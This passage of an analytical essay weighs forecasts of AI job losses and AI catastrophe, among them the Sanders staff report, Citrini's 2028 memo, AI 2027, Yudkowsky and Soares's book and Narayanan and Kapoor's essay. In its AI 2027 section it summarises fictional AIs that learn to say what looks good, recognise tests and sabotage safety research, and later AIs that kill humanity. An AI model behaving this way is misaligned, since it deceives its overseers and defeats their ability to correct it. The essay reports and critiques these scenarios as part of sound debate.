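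They acknowledged much of this, writing that nobody knows what will happen, that the analysis has all of ChatGPT's limitations, and that it describes one possible future in which corporations push automation aggressively. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) told readers that the analysis was based on ChatGPT, though not in the headline. But Information for Practice's *As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers* (2025) quotes Sanders as saying of the figure, "I am afraid it may be an underestimate."

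The report calls for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots and a minimum wage of at least $17 an hour. Large companies would have to give workers at least 20% of their stock and let them elect at least 45% of the board. The staff also want to more than double union membership, ban share buybacks and guarantee everyone a pension. Some of these proposals predate ChatGPT. The staff cite a 2020 analysis of Sanders's tax plans for their estimate that ending tax breaks on automation would raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years. The case for most of these measures depends very little on the 97 million figure. A good case for a 32-hour week, for example, would probably still hold if AI displaced 5 million people.

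### A memo from June 2028

On 22 February 2026, the research firm Citrini published a mass-unemployment scenario for investors, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (CitriniResearch, 2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is written as a memo from June 2028, with invented news headlines. In the memo, American unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. James van Geelen, who founded Citrini, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, wrote the piece and called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

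The scenario begins in late 2025, when AI coding tools become good enough for companies to consider building business software that they used to rent. Suppliers have to cut their prices to keep customers, then dismiss staff to protect their profits and spend part of the savings on AI. Their customers are doing the same. Because suppliers often charge per user, a customer that dismisses 15% of its workers also cancels 15% of its licences.

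In the scenario, AI agents are shopping on people's behalf by early 2027. They compare every price, look for a cheaper insurer each year, and avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments. Delivery apps, estate agents and card companies lose income that had depended on customers being too busy or too loyal to shop around.

In the memo's scenario, office workers who lose their jobs take worse ones. A product manager who earned $180,000, for example, makes $45,000 as an Uber driver. These workers also push down pay for everyone already doing such work. Consumer spending falls sharply, because the best-paid tenth of earners account for more than half of it. Citrini assumes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%, although savings delay the effect for two or three quarters. Companies with falling sales then buy more AI to cut costs, and dismiss more workers, in a cycle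 that Citrini calls a "feedback loop with no natural brake".

The losses then spread to lenders. Software companies that private equity firms had bought with borrowed money start to default, and many of the loans belong to life insurers, which had invested ordinary households' savings in them. Well-paid people with excellent credit records begin to miss mortgage payments. The government, which relies mostly on taxing wages, collects 12% less than expected just as more people need its help.

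The investor Michael Burry recommended the memo on X with the words "And you think I'm bearish." Share prices fell on the Monday after publication. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), a commentary on the memo, says the memo helped wipe billions off the value of American companies and that IBM's shares fell about 13% that day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says only that the week's dip "may have been" the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

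IBM is a poor example, because the memo never mentions it. Investors also had other reasons to sell. Fears about AI had already set off several rounds of selling over the previous year, and Brady (2026) reports in a newsletter that European markets dropped that Tuesday as new American tariffs took effect. Showing that the memo moved prices would require comparing the companies it named, such as DoorDash and Mastercard, with similar companies it left out. Even then, the result would show only that investors found the story frightening, or expected others to.

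The sales-pitch argument also applies to Citrini, Van Geelen's firm. It publishes investment research on Substack, so the attention probably helped its business whether or not the story was right.

### Would people stop spending?

The best-known reply came from Citadel Securities, a trading firm. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the report by the firm's strategist Frank Flight. His main objection is that the money companies save on wages doesn't disappear. If AI makes production cheaper, either prices fall and customers have more left to spend, or profits rise and companies reinvest them, distribute them to shareholders or pay some in tax. Flight argued that demand could collapse as the memo describes only if workers' income collapsed and the owners of capital spent none of theirs.

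An example from the memo suggests that his condition is too strict. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million in wages, of which AI suppliers and the company's owners each get $15 million. Suppose the workers would have spent 90% of the lost wages, or $27 million, leaving aside taxes and anything they earn in new jobs. If the AI suppliers spend their whole $15 million on chips, buildings and engineers, the owners have to spend or invest $12 million, 80% of their gain, to keep total demand unchanged. If they spend or invest only half their gain, demand falls by $4.5 million.

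So demand can fall even if the owners spend quite a lot. But $4.5 million is much less than the $30 million in lost wages, and governments can make up such a shortfall by sending people money. The disaster in the memo depends on politicians failing to do this almost as much as on AI succeeding, and in June 2028 the memo has Congress still arguing about how to do it.

Workers' share of national income falls to similar levels in the memo (46%) and in the extreme scenario that Anthropic published in September 2026 (45.2%). But the memo describes a recession, while Anthropic's scenario describes an economy about a third larger than it would have been without AI. Most of the difference comes from the loss of demand when unemployed people stop spending, which is central to the memo but left out of Anthropic's model.

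Flight also doubted that AI could spread so quickly. Companies usually adopt a new technology slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the easy uses run out. Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing than is used today, and the extra demand would raise its price. Employers have no reason to automate a task if a machine costs more than a worker. But higher prices would slow adoption only if the supply of chips and electricity failed to keep up with demand. The memo assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper, until an agent costing $200 a month can do the product manager's work.

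He pointed out that advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that daily use of AI at work was stable. This doesn't contradict the memo, which said that the feedback loops had not begun. Later figures are harder to reconcile with its timetable. In the memo's scenario, there are about 1.7 unemployed people for every job opening by October 2026, but the actual numbers were about equal in July.

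Several objections rest on history. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, cites an analyst's favourite example, frozen food, which helped shrink farming's share of jobs while people found other work. Flight recalled that in 1930 Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week because he underestimated how much people would want to buy. The memo's answer, like Amodei's, is that AI could do the new jobs too. Past experience can't settle whether that is true. Flight made a stronger argument that much work is physical, depends on relationships, or needs someone to take legal responsibility.

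Robert Armstrong, a Financial Times columnist who had criticised the memo, later suggested that a weaker version might hold up. He discussed the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for a period around 1800 when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. Allen told him that Britain and the United States had been in another pause since the early 1970s.

Sanders's staff open their report with much the same claim, that since 1973 productivity has risen 150% while the average worker's real wages have fallen by nearly $30 a week. Their wage series leaves out benefits such as health insurance, which makes workers look worse off than they are. Output grew in both periods, so the pause supports Sanders's complaint about who gets the gains much better than it supports Citrini's crash scenario.

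### What OpenAI asked for

In the memo's scenario, the most radical proposal before Congress would give the public a claim on the returns from AI. Six weeks after the memo appeared, OpenAI proposed something similar in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a short paper of policy ideas, which Altman described as a starting point. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI calls for sweeping economic reforms amid rapid growth of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the paper's claim that a transition to superintelligence is beginning and that no one knows exactly how it will unfold.

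OpenAI's paper mainly proposes a public wealth fund that would pay some of the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens. The Decoder also lists higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), the company wants safety nets that trigger automatically, without waiting for a new law. Some of the other proposals would help OpenAI more directly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) mentions faster construction of the electricity grid, which AI companies need for their data centres. But the paper would also have data centres cover their own energy costs, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*.

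A wealth fund would have to be very large to replace lost wages. A fund earning 4% a year would need $8.5 trillion to pay each of about 340 million Americans $1,000 a year. If the fund owned all of Anthropic at the $2 trillion valuation suggested for its stock market listing, the same return would pay each person about $235 a year. The payments could become substantial if AI made its owners far richer, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, but the fund would do little for displaced workers if AI put millions of people out of work without producing such profits.

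OpenAI and Sanders's staff overlap more than their language suggests:

| | Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Working week | 32 hours as the legal standard, no loss of pay | Trials of a four-day week, no loss of pay |
| Sharing the gains | Large companies give workers at least 20% of their stock | A public fund pays citizens |
| Taxes | A robot tax; no more tax breaks for automation | Taxes on AI earnings and automated labour; higher capital gains taxes for top earners |
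| People who lose jobs | Better unemployment insurance; severance paid in shares | Automatic safety nets; benefits that move with the worker |

Sanders and OpenAI differ most over who decides how companies use AI. Sanders wants workers to have almost half the seats on the board and unions strong enough to bargain over automation, so that workers could block or slow the replacement of staff. A dividend from a public fund would reach people after their employer had decided to replace them, and OpenAI could go on selling AI to employers who want fewer staff. That suits OpenAI, but having no new taxes would suit it too, and it proposed several. A better test of its commitment will be whether it supports these taxes once they are in a bill. Altman proposed licensing in 2023 but had turned against it by 2025, which is some reason to doubt that OpenAI will.

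Trade unions have mostly sought protection in contracts. Sanders's staff describe agreements in which dockworkers on both coasts won limits on replacing them with machines, and actors in commercials won protection against the use of their work to train AI. At ZeniMax, a games company owned by Microsoft, testers got a commitment that AI would support their work without harming them.

A dockworker with such a contract keeps a wage that no plausible dividend would match. But only 9% of American workers belonged to a union in 2024, and these agreements mainly help people who already have jobs. The Stanford payroll study suggests that beginners have been affected most so far, some of whom may never have been hired. A public fund would at least pay them something.

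### Counting the jobs that AI takes

OpenAI's automatic safety nets would need a reliable signal that AI is destroying jobs, and the United States doesn't have a good one. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Congress does not appear to have passed it by late 2026. Sanders's staff proposed a similar change to the WARN Act, which requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs. Their change would extend the act to smaller layoffs and require companies to say when automation is the cause.

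Both proposals rely on employers to explain their own decisions, and employers have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Saying that software now does the work makes a chief executive sound efficient, and it avoids admitting to falling sales or to hiring too many people, as many companies did during the pandemic. A company that sells AI also advertises its product when it says AI has replaced some of its own staff. Altman's complaint about employers who blame AI for ordinary layoffs was therefore plausible, though it also helped his own company, which many people hold responsible for job losses.

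Other employers have reasons not to say that AI is replacing workers. JPMorgan Chase warned in a financial filing, quoted by Sanders's staff, that displacement by AI could affect morale and retention. The staff also want workers who lose their jobs to AI to receive substantial severance in shares. If that became law, a company that reported AI as the cause would owe those workers stock, so many companies would probably report another cause.

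Even an honest employer might struggle to say whether AI caused a layoff. Software may have taken over the work, or managers may only expect that it will. A company may also cut jobs to free up money for data centres, even if AI does none of the work those employees did. A form with a single box marked "AI" would combine all three cases, although only the first shows that the technology can replace the workers.

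Politicians' evidence already blurs the difference between layoffs caused by AI and layoffs that merely happened around the same time. Sanders's staff published a table that sets companies' statements about AI beside their layoffs. They list 21,000 job cuts at Meta since 2022 next to the company's 2025 claim that superintelligence was in sight. Many of those cuts came before companies could have made much use of ChatGPT. They also list 70,000 jobs cut at Walmart over five years beside its remarks about automated warehouses. The staff don't claim in the table that AI caused the layoffs, but readers will probably assume that it did.

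A report on AI and jobs from Rep. Foushee's office (2025) cites the 153,074 job cuts that American employers announced in October 2025, nearly three times September's total. That figure, from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, covers cuts made for any reason. Employers had announced more than 1.1 million cuts for the year by then. They attributed nearly 55,000 cuts to AI in all of 2025, at most about 5% of the year's total.

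JPMorgan's forecast is easier to check. In 2025 it told investors that it expected its operations staff to shrink by about 10% over roughly five years, while the business grew by more than 25%. If both happen, each remaining employee will handle about 40% more business. Investors will be able to see whether staff numbers fell, but not how many of those jobs would have gone without AI.

Researchers could better estimate AI's effect on jobs by combining payroll records with the dates on which companies introduced each AI system. They could then compare each company's hiring and dismissals with those of similar companies that had not yet adopted the same tools. This would also detect reduced hiring of beginners, and it wouldn't rely on anyone's stated reasons for job cuts. Companies would still have to disclose what they had bought and when they began using it, but a reporting law could require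 that more easily than an honest account of why each person lost a job.

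## How campaigners for a slowdown use extinction scenarios

Campaigners for a slowdown still draw on three texts published in 2025 by people who feared something worse than job losses. *AI 2027*, published in April, is a story that gives dates for its events. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released in October, calls for a ban. A reader can find the story plausible without accepting the book's argument, and can sign the statement without accepting either.

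### A story with dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with the forecaster Eli Lifland and their colleagues Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style. *AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses its own AI systems to speed up its research. The speed-up is given as a multiplier, where 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

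| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes quickly, but fails at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | Does most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 |

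In the scenario, the pace of research grows much more slowly than the workforce. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, but its research goes only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and someone has to decide which ones are worth running. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, so even when research on them goes 10 times as fast, AI improves only about five times as fast overall.

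The danger comes from how OpenBrain trains these systems. It rewards them for completing tasks and appearing honest, but it can detect dishonesty only where it can check their answers. Agent-3 therefore learns to say what looks good. Agent-4 develops its own aims and sabotages safety research so that its successor will serve Agent-4 instead of the company. In September 2027, researchers find signs of this but no proof. By then China has stolen an earlier model, and its leading company is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

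The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, later systems take over much of the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 they kill humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems that people can understand. Humanity survives, though a small group holds enormous power. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then wrote a more hopeful one from the same starting point. They say neither ending is a recommendation, but that slowing down would be the better choice.

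They told a story partly because claims about the future are often too vague to check, and working out each month made them face questions they could have skipped in a general argument. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, while he was trying to guess what would really happen. On the Lawfare podcast he said that very few people were thinking about superintelligence through "actual concrete stories".

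Lifland acknowledged in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that detail makes a story less probable, so he and his colleagues aimed for the most plausible story at the level of detail they had chosen. Even the title misled people, because when they published the story, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match people at most mental work, but that a later date was more likely than not. Alexander's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and in November 2025 the team added a note about the timing to the story itself. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommends reading the story both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convert the reader.

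In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the story. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In the story, OpenBrain's executives make the same argument for carrying on with Agent-4. Campaigners can fairly say that Vance paid attention, but little in the interview suggests that the story made him more willing to slow down.

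### An argument for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or how it would kill people. Their book includes an invented story about an AI that escapes, but they offer it as an illustration. They compare themselves to a spectator who can't predict the moves in a game between an ordinary player and the best chess program but knows the program will win.

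Their argument has roughly six steps. Engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they can't tell from those numbers what it aims to do. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue goals persistently, because persistence gets results. The goals it acquires will differ from those its makers intended. Almost any such goal would be easier to achieve with the energy and materials that people need to live. A superintelligence would win the resulting conflict. People would get no second attempt, so engineers couldn't learn from the failure as they normally do.

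The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Yudkowsky and Soares support with an analogy to evolution. Sugar provided energy, so natural selection favoured human ancestors who sought it out. Their descendants invented sweeteners that taste like sugar but provide almost no energy. In the same way, a machine trained to be helpful might end up pursuing something that merely coincided with helpfulness during training.

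The analogy shows that training can produce unintended aims, but not that it nearly always will. Unlike evolution, developers have intentions and can test a system, find a fault and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on a weak system can't show how it will behave once it is strong enough to win. Agent-4 illustrates this difficulty by recognising when OpenBrain is testing it. But this argument gives more support to the claim that nobody has shown superintelligence to be safe than to the claim that it would almost certainly be fatal. For the conclusion to be 95% likely, the six steps would need an average probability of more than 99%, each given the ones before it.

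The book also contradicts the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain slows down and makes its systems trustworthy within months. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to knowing how to do that, so a careful company would kill everyone as surely as a careless one. They therefore want a treaty under which governments would monitor anyone with more than a handful of advanced AI chips and shut down illegal data centres, by force if necessary. Someone who expects extinction with 10% probability may prefer testing and audits, which cost far less. The case for the treaty therefore depends on showing that extinction is nearly certain, which is harder to prove than a 10% risk.

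### A ban with two conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence avoids that burden. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Extinction comes last in its list of concerns, which also includes lost freedoms and people becoming economically obsolete, so someone who worries only about jobs could sign it.

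This helps to explain the range of people who signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, and so did Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories were a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the pope on AI, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. More than 100,000 people eventually added their names. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, though all three had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023. Unlike the 2023 statement, this one would have stopped work that OpenAI, at least, openly said it was doing.

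The ban would be harder to lift than the pause proposed in 2023. Researchers disagree widely about the chance of extinction, so broad consensus on safety is unlikely soon. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached consensus. Supporters can reply that the people who want to build the technology should bear the burden of proof.

It is also unclear when the ban would start to apply because, as with the 2023 pause, a developer can't be sure beforehand how capable its next model will be. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes from a system that can take over all its coding to superintelligence in nine months, largely inside its own data centres. If anything like that is possible, a government would have to intervene well before anyone had built what the statement would prohibit. A workable law would need an earlier limit, perhaps on computing power or automated AI research,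 and the signatories might not agree on one.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

Kokotajlo and his colleagues now run the AI Futures Project, which has been grading their story against events. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland compared the speed of actual progress with the speed in the story, so that 100% would mean exactly on schedule. He put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65%. These are some of the results for 2025:

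| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

A July 2026 note raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%. If progress continued at a constant percentage of the scenario's pace, the superintelligence that OpenBrain builds in December 2027 would arrive in May 2029 at 65%, and between April 2028 and February 2029 at 70–90%. In early 2026, the project had estimated a later date, with the move from automated coding to superintelligence ending by mid-2030, because it expected growth in computing power to slow.

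The increase from 65% to 70–90% doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up. In August the team dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those for coding tests in mid-2025, which were among its least accurate. The method of averaging matters about as much. The 65% came from averaging by category, so that the many predictions about computing power would not dominate. If Lifland had averaged the individual predictions instead, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%.

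The graders' own reputations depend on the grade, and they chose which predictions to count. But they have not graded themselves especially generously. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post by an outsider, credited AI with 82% on the coding test by late September 2025, close to the story's figure, while Lifland counted only the 74.5% that a model had reached by August. The team also published its calculations and lowered its score after deciding that it had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers at the start. In reply to another forum post, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, the team agreed that its median dates were all later than 2027. An independent grader using predictions chosen in advance would still be more convincing.

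The whole story depends on AI speeding up AI research, which is hard to measure. In August 2026, estimates of how much AI speeds up coding alone varied widely. Anthropic's staff put the figure at four times on average in an internal survey in April. A study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who valued AI highly had been less willing to take part. Kokotajlo estimated two times. If METR's figure is closer to the truth, AI has hardly begun to speed up AI research.

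The AI Futures Project found two clear misses by August. In the story, China's government takes control of the country's AI research in mid-2026 and directs most new chips to one site, but the graders saw no sign of this. They said their biggest predictive error was about public interest in AI. AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, but the results of the survey they had chosen to measure this had not changed.

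Good marks for AI 2027's forecasts about 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence about whether AI will kill anyone. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that their forecasts up to the end of 2026 were much better grounded than the rest, because they mostly extended existing trends. The claims that matter most to campaigners, that AI will automate its own development and acquire hostile aims, are about 2027 and later. One reader commented under the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that nobody can yet grade claims about alignment the way they grade claims about test scores.

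Kokotajlo has grown more worried since early 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for AI taking over coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project reports that he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. It has also published proposals for regulating AI, so the team now campaigns for policies as well as checking the accuracy of the forecast behind them.

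### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists whose doubts about extinction probabilities came up earlier, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades.

They reject the premise that more capable AI quickly transforms the world. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Hospitals, banks and courts adopt new tools slowly because mistakes there can do serious harm. Electric motors took decades to raise factory productivity because owners first had to rearrange the buildings around them.

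Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of intelligence as a single scale on which a machine could far surpass people. They focus instead on power, the ability to change the world, which they think people have gained mainly through tools and institutions. People equipped with AI would therefore be much harder to overpower than people without it. Developers and users could keep control by limiting what a system may do, monitoring it and shutting it off when it misbehaves, as they do with other dangerous machinery. These claims contradict the fifth step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, that a superintelligence would win. They also make the third step less important, since a badly aligned system with little access would do limited damage.

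In *AI 2027*, the slow spread of technology does little to delay OpenBrain, because its AI improves inside the company before most of the economy has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could improve so fast, since research also needs experiments and knowledge that systems can gain only by being used in the world. *AI 2027* allows for some of this, so 50,000 superb programmers make OpenBrain's research only four times as fast. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much these needs slow research, and partly about whether a company would keep control of its AI when it fears a rival. OpenBrain has the monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but lets Agent-4 run its cybersecurity because it fears China more than it fears the AI.

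The evidence up to 2026 can't show whether Narayanan and Kapoor or *AI 2027* is right. The labour market has hardly changed, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but that also fits *AI 2027*, in which AI has created jobs as well as taken them by late 2026 and share prices are booming. The two accounts diverge only if AI begins to do most AI research. If progress then stays steady, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right, but if its pace suddenly multiplies, they will look wrong and there may be little time left to respond.

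In a joint article in November 2025, the two sides agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that nobody has solved alignment, and that governments should watch for a company secretly automating its research. Their main policy dispute is over whether to restrict AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to become more resilient, with many people able to use AI defensively. They think confining AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and leave everyone depending on those few to make no mistakes.

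### Which warnings make people act

Campaigners also disagree about whether the public should hear about extinction at all. The Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI risks, studied this question with the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. For the study, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

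Each person answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On average, a person saw each message about three times. Researchers use this method because people who rate messages one at a time often give nearly everything a high score.

Messages about jobs performed best, closely followed by those about children, which performed most consistently. Messages about weapons did modestly well. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest overall. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the paper's detailed results it ranked fourth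 of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three ideas from psychology. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and they pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations for AI. They also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked briefly in May 2023 and stayed low, while searches about AI and suicide, and about regulation, jumped after news in 2025 of a 16-year-old's suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

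On this basis they advise campaigners to start with harms that people already recognise, including threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Their own test doesn't support the advice on mental health. A badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the theme's average, but people also chose the theme's other two messages as the least persuasive about as often as the most. The evidence for the theme comes mainly from the searches and from a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Jobs also have a weakness as a theme, because people in focus groups cared deeply about work but seldom thought of it as a political matter, and often felt that retraining was their own responsibility.

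The test also ranks the 18 messages only against each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them is persuasive. Nobody in the study signed a petition or called a politician. Three sentences are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction, and a sentence on a screen lacks the authority of a scientist who has just given up a well-paid job to say it. In the Hoes and Gilardi experiments, headlines about extinction did change how readers rated AI's dangers, so the difficulty may be in turning worry into action.

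The organisations behind the test have an interest in the result, since at least two of them work on campaigns or public messaging and the paper recommends more message testing. But they also worry about extinction, and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. The result is a little more believable because they presumably wanted those warnings to work on everyone else.

Campaigners who focus on immediate harms hope that public anger will produce laws that also protect against catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that politicians might stop at parental controls. Laws might also miss systems that are never released. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain promises to show its models to British officials before deployment, but counts only public release as deployment, so the officials learn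 nothing about the systems OpenBrain uses internally. A law written to protect teenagers from chatbots could easily leave out internal systems too. Voters who have heard only about jobs and children might also feel misled if the campaign then asked them to support a ban on superintelligence.

The events of autumn 2026 are a poor test of Trippenbach and colleagues' argument, which was about the general public. Extinction was in the news again after Coxon's resignation and the Security Council session, and Irreplaceable began its campaign in December, but most of this was the work of researchers, executives and funded organisations. The flat survey results that the AI Futures Project reported in August support Trippenbach and colleagues' view that few people rank AI among the most important problems, though they predate the autumn. Irreplaceable offers a better test, if it can show whether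 large numbers of people without a professional interest in AI will join a campaign based on extinction.

The nuclear freeze movement, Irreplaceable's model, is an awkward precedent for Trippenbach and colleagues. They list *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the works that successfully mobilised the public, and explain in a footnote that people then could still remember the Second World War and its ruined cities. That may be true of Europe and Japan, but most Americans who watched the film had never seen a bombed city. Fear of a catastrophe that people have never experienced can evidently move them, at least when they have pictures of it and a simple demand to support.

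### Does apocalyptic language encourage violence?

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that talk of doom contributes to attacks like this one. She writes that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply.

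Before the attack, the suspect told journalists making a podcast that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". Abrams also describes a manifesto that explained how AI would destroy humanity and listed AI executives to kill. Fear of extinction was therefore probably at least part of the suspect's motive, though a court may hear evidence that Abrams did not have.

Her claim about language requires a further inference, because it isn't clear from her account whose warnings he had read or heard, or whether he would have turned to violence over something else. Polls cited by Trippenbach and colleagues find that around 60% of people worry about losing control of AI. In the United States alone that would be more than 150 million adults, of whom a handful at most have attacked anyone over it. Fear of AI is therefore a very poor predictor of violence. It could still be a cause, because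 a message that pushes one listener in 50 million towards murder could get people killed without showing up in a survey.

Abrams's other examples are weaker. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to destroy industrial society as a whole, and he began mailing bombs in 1978, long before there were AI companies to issue warnings. She also cites the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. None of the dead, who include a landlord and a border patrol agent, were building AI.

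Most of the alarming statements Abrams quotes come from the industry, including Altman, Musk and Anthropic. If campaigners toned down their language, the public would still hear from the people making AI that it might end humanity. Abrams accepts that companies must be open about the risks, and asks only that they rely on facts instead of fear. That advice is reasonable for film trailers, but it is less helpful to someone who sincerely believes there is a 10% chance that everyone will die. No wording makes that sound reassuring, and keeping quiet would deprive others of the chance to prevent it.

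The argument is most uncomfortable for those who say superintelligence will almost surely kill everyone, because a reader who believes them may conclude that killing one executive is justified. Yudkowsky has faced this objection since 2023, when he wrote in Time that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He distinguishes between states enforcing a treaty and individuals breaking the law, and says that individual attacks would not work, because other companies and countries would carry on and the public would turn against the cause. This is a sound answer to a potential attacker, but it depends on a prediction that a desperate person might not share, so a flat moral rule against violence gives more protection.

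Stop AI, a group that blockades AI companies' offices, had a rule against violence and had to enforce it five months before the attack on Sam Altman's home. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a warning about one of the group's founders. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and alerted the police. Campaign groups are sometimes the first to notice that a frightened supporter is becoming dangerous, so officials have a practical reason to stay in contact with them.

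## Models announced as too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model and declined to publish it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model and said it would share it with only about fifty organisations. Journalists described both models as too dangerous to release, though neither company used that phrase in its announcement. Warnings like these are easier to check than warnings of extinction, because the model already exists and outsiders can eventually test it. They are also useful for judging the argument that such warnings are sales pitches, since each company was describing its own product.

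### GPT-2's nine-month wait

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) claimed that the model's writing could come close to human quality. But even on familiar subjects, only about half the samples were reasonable, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI published a research paper and a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

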